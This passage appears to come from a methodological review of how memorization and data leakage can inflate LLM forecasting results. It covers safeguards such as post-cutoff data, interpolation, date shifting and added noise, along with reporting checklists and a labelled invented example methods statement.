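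Capstick and colleagues showed only that GPT-3.5 did not complete random rows exactly when given this prompt. Its score of 0.20 on random hypothyroid rows is about as good as its score on the start of that file. They gave no score for random rows of unseen data, so it is unclear whether 0.20 reflects partial memory or only that the rows look alike. The test also required complete rows, although a prediction needs only the diagnosis. It covered only one of the three models in the main experiments. Bordt and colleagues found somewhat stronger signs of memorization in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5, so the result may not apply to GPT-4-turbo, which Capstick and colleagues also used.

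Better evidence for AutoElicit comes from a private dataset of 371 days on which clinicians had established whether a person with dementia had a urinary tract infection. No language model could have trained on these data, yet AutoElicit still outperformed a statistical model with uninformative starting values. The method can therefore work without memorized rows, although memory may still have affected its results on the public datasets. Capstick and colleagues also suspected memorization in a competing method because it did surprisingly well on two public datasets but poorly on unseen private data.

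### Data from after the cutoff

To support their argument, Gruver and colleagues tested GPT-3 on three series recorded after its training cutoff of September 2021: hourly traffic in Istanbul in May 2023, the daily share price of the chipmaker TSMC in 2022, and daily electricity figures for Turkey in 2022. GPT-3 forecast the last 30 values of each series about as well as standard methods, or better.

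This shows that GPT-3 had some real forecasting skill. Gruver and colleagues also took it as support for their belief that memory did not explain the benchmark results, but a model can have skill and still benefit from memory. Measuring that benefit would have required similar series from before and after the cutoff, with baselines for both periods. The test also used only three forecast windows and did not include LLaMA-2.

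Bordt and colleagues compared GPT-4's errors on the same five financial series in 2020 and 2022. Its average error rose from 0.14% to 0.59% for the dollar-euro exchange rate, and from 0.25% to 1.60% for Netflix's share price. In 2022, GPT-4 did worse than the persistence forecast on all five series. But they reported the persistence forecast's error only for 2022, so readers cannot tell how much of the increase came from less predictable markets.

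Some studies report only that they used data from after the model's training cutoff. *FLAIRR-TS* (2025), which tests a forecasting system on influenza and weather data, states that every test date falls after the model's known training cutoff. The statement gives neither the cutoff nor the test dates, which a reader needs to check it.

Even a correct statement about safeguards goes out of date. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hindcast* that questions about events still in the future for last year's models fall within the training data of this year's models. A safeguard therefore applies only to a particular combination of model and dataset, and anyone who reuses the data with a newer model has to check it again.

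### Derived, shifted and noisy data

Williams and colleagues ranked their safeguards for the 71 tasks in *Context is Key*. They first looked for regularly updated sources with data from after the models' cutoffs. Their second choice was to compute new series from raw records. They shifted dates or added noise only as a last resort, because such changes can affect the task or contradict common knowledge, such as when holidays fall. An appendix lists the safeguard for each source.

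| Safeguard | Tasks | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Data from after the cutoffs | 17 | Road traffic, regional unemployment, physical experiments |
| Series computed from raw records | 26 | Montreal fire department call-outs |
| Simulated data | 3 | Artificial series |
| Dates shifted by one day | 9 | Sunlight and cloud cover |
| Added noise | 16 | Solar power, electricity use, cash withdrawals |

The 17 tasks in the first row use data from 2024, which is after GPT-4o's training cutoff but not after that of a newer model such as GPT-5.5.

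The fire department series are a stronger version of the idea behind interpolation, because adding up many log entries from memory to get a monthly count is much harder than averaging two known figures. Williams and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that the models had not learned the monthly counts from another source. Their account of these tasks is also unclear, because the main text gives the fire log as an example of a source with data from after the cutoffs, while the appendix relies only on the data having been processed.

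A one-day shift suits sunlight data because it preserves the time of day and almost exactly the season. However, a model that recalled the value for the false date would get the sunlight at the same hour on a neighbouring day, which may be nearly right in settled weather. The noise is weaker still. Its standard deviation is 3% of that of the data in each window, so the original values account for

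1 / (1 + 0.03²) = 99.9%

of the variance of the noisy ones. A model that remembered the originals would keep almost all of its advantage.

In *Context is Key*, Williams and colleagues documented what they did to each source but did not measure whether it reduced recall. Readers can miss such documentation. For example, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, lists *Context is Key* as a static archive with no leakage control.

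### Details that can change the result

Safeguards can affect scores more than the choice of model does. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 300 questions about past events under three search conditions. GLM-5 scored 45 out of 100 without web search, 56 when the search excluded pages dated after a set day and a filter removed pages that mentioned later events, and 72 with the date limit alone. Across the four models, dropping the filter raised scores by 13 to 16 points. Not all of this increase is leakage, because the filter also removed some legitimate evidence. In the main benchmark, the best and worst of 27 model configurations differed by 11 points.

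OracleProto therefore defines a run by everything that could change its result. This includes the questions, the model and its cutoff, the last date from which the model may use information, the limits on searching, and the rules for writing prompts and scoring answers. A question is valid for a model only if

model's cutoff ≤ last permitted date < date of the outcome.

Ma and colleagues log questions that fail this condition but do not count them as wrong answers. In their benchmark, the latest date recorded for any model is 10 March 2026, and the earliest permitted date is 11 March. The date recorded for Claude Opus 4.6 is 4 February 2026, about half a year after its stated training cutoff of August 2025, so it is probably a release date. A release date is a safer limit than a training cutoff, for which a gap of one day would be worrying. Researchers should state which they use.

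OracleProto also comes with a manifest, a file that identifies the study's inputs by their hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. Readers can compare hashes to confirm that they have the same version of the data, which is useful for series that agencies revise. As Ma and colleagues note, a hash cannot show whether a commercial model has changed. Their results came from 45 runs, and they could not detect whether a developer had updated a model between runs. Fezzi recorded both the version the audit requested and the version that answered. Requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash had gone to Gemini 3.6 Flash because Google now used the old name for the newer model.

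Xu and colleagues advise researchers to describe the design of their evaluation and list the ways in which information could still leak. Ma and colleagues do this in an appendix. They warn of inaccurate cutoffs, changed web pages, questions that give away their answers, and possible undisclosed web searches by a developer's service. They also report that one question, which asked for the top three drivers in the Monaco Grand Prix, did not work as intended because a race report appeared on the last day from which the models could use information. They kept the question in the results because removing questions after seeing the answers would have changed the test.

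A report of remaining leakage also needs to state whether the rate is per search result or per forecast, because a model can read several results for each forecast. In a sample of 10,000 search results that had passed the filter, 137, or 1.37%, revealed later events. GLM-5 had between seven and eight filtered results to read per attempt at a question. If leaks were spread independently, about one attempt in ten would include at least one. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, so the true share may be lower.

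### What a reader needs

For a numerical test that uses random dates and interpolated values, a study should report the following.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Source of the records, their release dates and the download date | Agencies revise figures, and a later version can contain information that nobody had at the forecast origin |
| Range of eligible dates, spacing rule and random seed | Others can repeat the draw and check that nobody picked favourable dates |
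| Interpolation rule and the day assigned to each record | Placing monthly averages on the wrong day can cause a larger error than the forecast itself |
| Records, names and dates in the prompt | The prompt may reveal a neighbour of the target or make the series easy to look up in memory |
| Model version that answered, its settings, cutoff and release date | Developers can change the model behind a name |
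| Wording and results of the recall probe, including refusals | A failed probe means little if the model mostly declined to answer |
| Baselines on the same altered data | Interpolated values are easier to forecast than published ones |
| Results before and after the cutoff, with baselines for both | A later period may be harder for every forecaster |
| Remaining ways in which memory could help | Readers can judge which of them matter for their purpose |

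Missing or invalid forecasts also belong in the report. In Fezzi's audit, six of 7,068 requests to DeepSeek produced no answer because the model's reasoning exceeded the length limit. Ma and colleagues give refusals and invalid answers a score of zero. Numerical forecasts have no natural equivalent to that zero, and leaving out the missing ones favours a model that declines hard questions. The evaluator can report how many forecasts are missing and score the baselines on both the full set and the answered questions.

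### A methods statement for the CO2 example

The statement below shows how these items fit into a few paragraphs. The model and all the results are invented.

> We downloaded NOAA's monthly CO2 averages for Mauna Loa on 5 December 2026 and published a hash of the file. From the 112 months between June 2016 and September 2025, we drew 30 forecast origins at random, at least three months apart (seed 4817). Each prompt named the series and gave the 18 averages up to the origin with their true dates. The target was a random day between the second and third averages after the origin. We placed each average at the middle of its month and computed the held-out value by linear interpolation, and the prompt explained this rule. On the day of the download, we tested Model A, version 2, without web access. Its developer gives December 2025 as its training cutoff and released it in April 2026. It answered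 all 30 questions, with a mean absolute error of 0.40 ppm. Adding the latest yearly rise to the previous year's value gave an error of 0.50 ppm on the same targets. For nine later origins, from December 2025 to August 2026, the errors were 0.55 ppm for Model A and 0.50 ppm for the simple method. We also asked Model A for the 60 monthly averages on either side of the 30 earlier targets, without supplying any data. It answered 56 times, with a mean absolute error of 0.25 ppm. An estimate from the usual seasonal pattern and trend had an error of 0.60 ppm on the same 56 values. Model A may therefore have used remembered averages in its forecasts. It may also have stored daily readings, annual averages or other forecasters' predictions.

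These results do not show that "memorization was prevented". Model A had memorized the neighbouring averages to within 0.25 ppm, and interpolating between them would have given a smaller error than its forecasts had. It evidently did not interpolate every time, but it may have done so sometimes, or combined the memorized values with the data. Model A lost its advantage over the simple method after the cutoff, but this does not settle the matter, because the nine forecasts there overlap so much that they amount to only about three independent ones.

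The evidence shows only that the monthly table did not contain the held-out values, that Model A forecast them slightly better than a simple method, and that its memory was accurate enough to explain the difference. If the model had recalled the averages no better than the seasonal estimate, and a test with edited data had found no influence from the true values, the evaluator could say that several checks had found no sign of recall. Even then, it would be too strong to say that recall had been "prevented", because another prompt might lead the model to recall more.

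### Releasing the test items

Since the monthly records are public, anyone with the code, the seed and the same version of the data can rebuild the test. Releasing the prompts and answers makes checking easier, and Fezzi released every prompt and reply. With interpolated data, however, a file that pairs each question with its held-out value publishes a number that was not in the public record, and a later model may train on it.

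An evaluator can reduce this risk by releasing the code and seed openly but requiring registration to download the finished items. Bordt and colleagues tested only one dataset with such a restriction, a set of credit records. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could name its columns but showed no sign of having memorized its rows.

Even a few sample items can enter the training data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorized the first rows of all six freely available tables in the same study, probably because programmers often display those rows in shared notebooks. For two of the tables, the tests found no memorization of later rows. Items that a paper prints as examples should therefore not count towards the scores of later models. Items drawn with a different seed can replace them.
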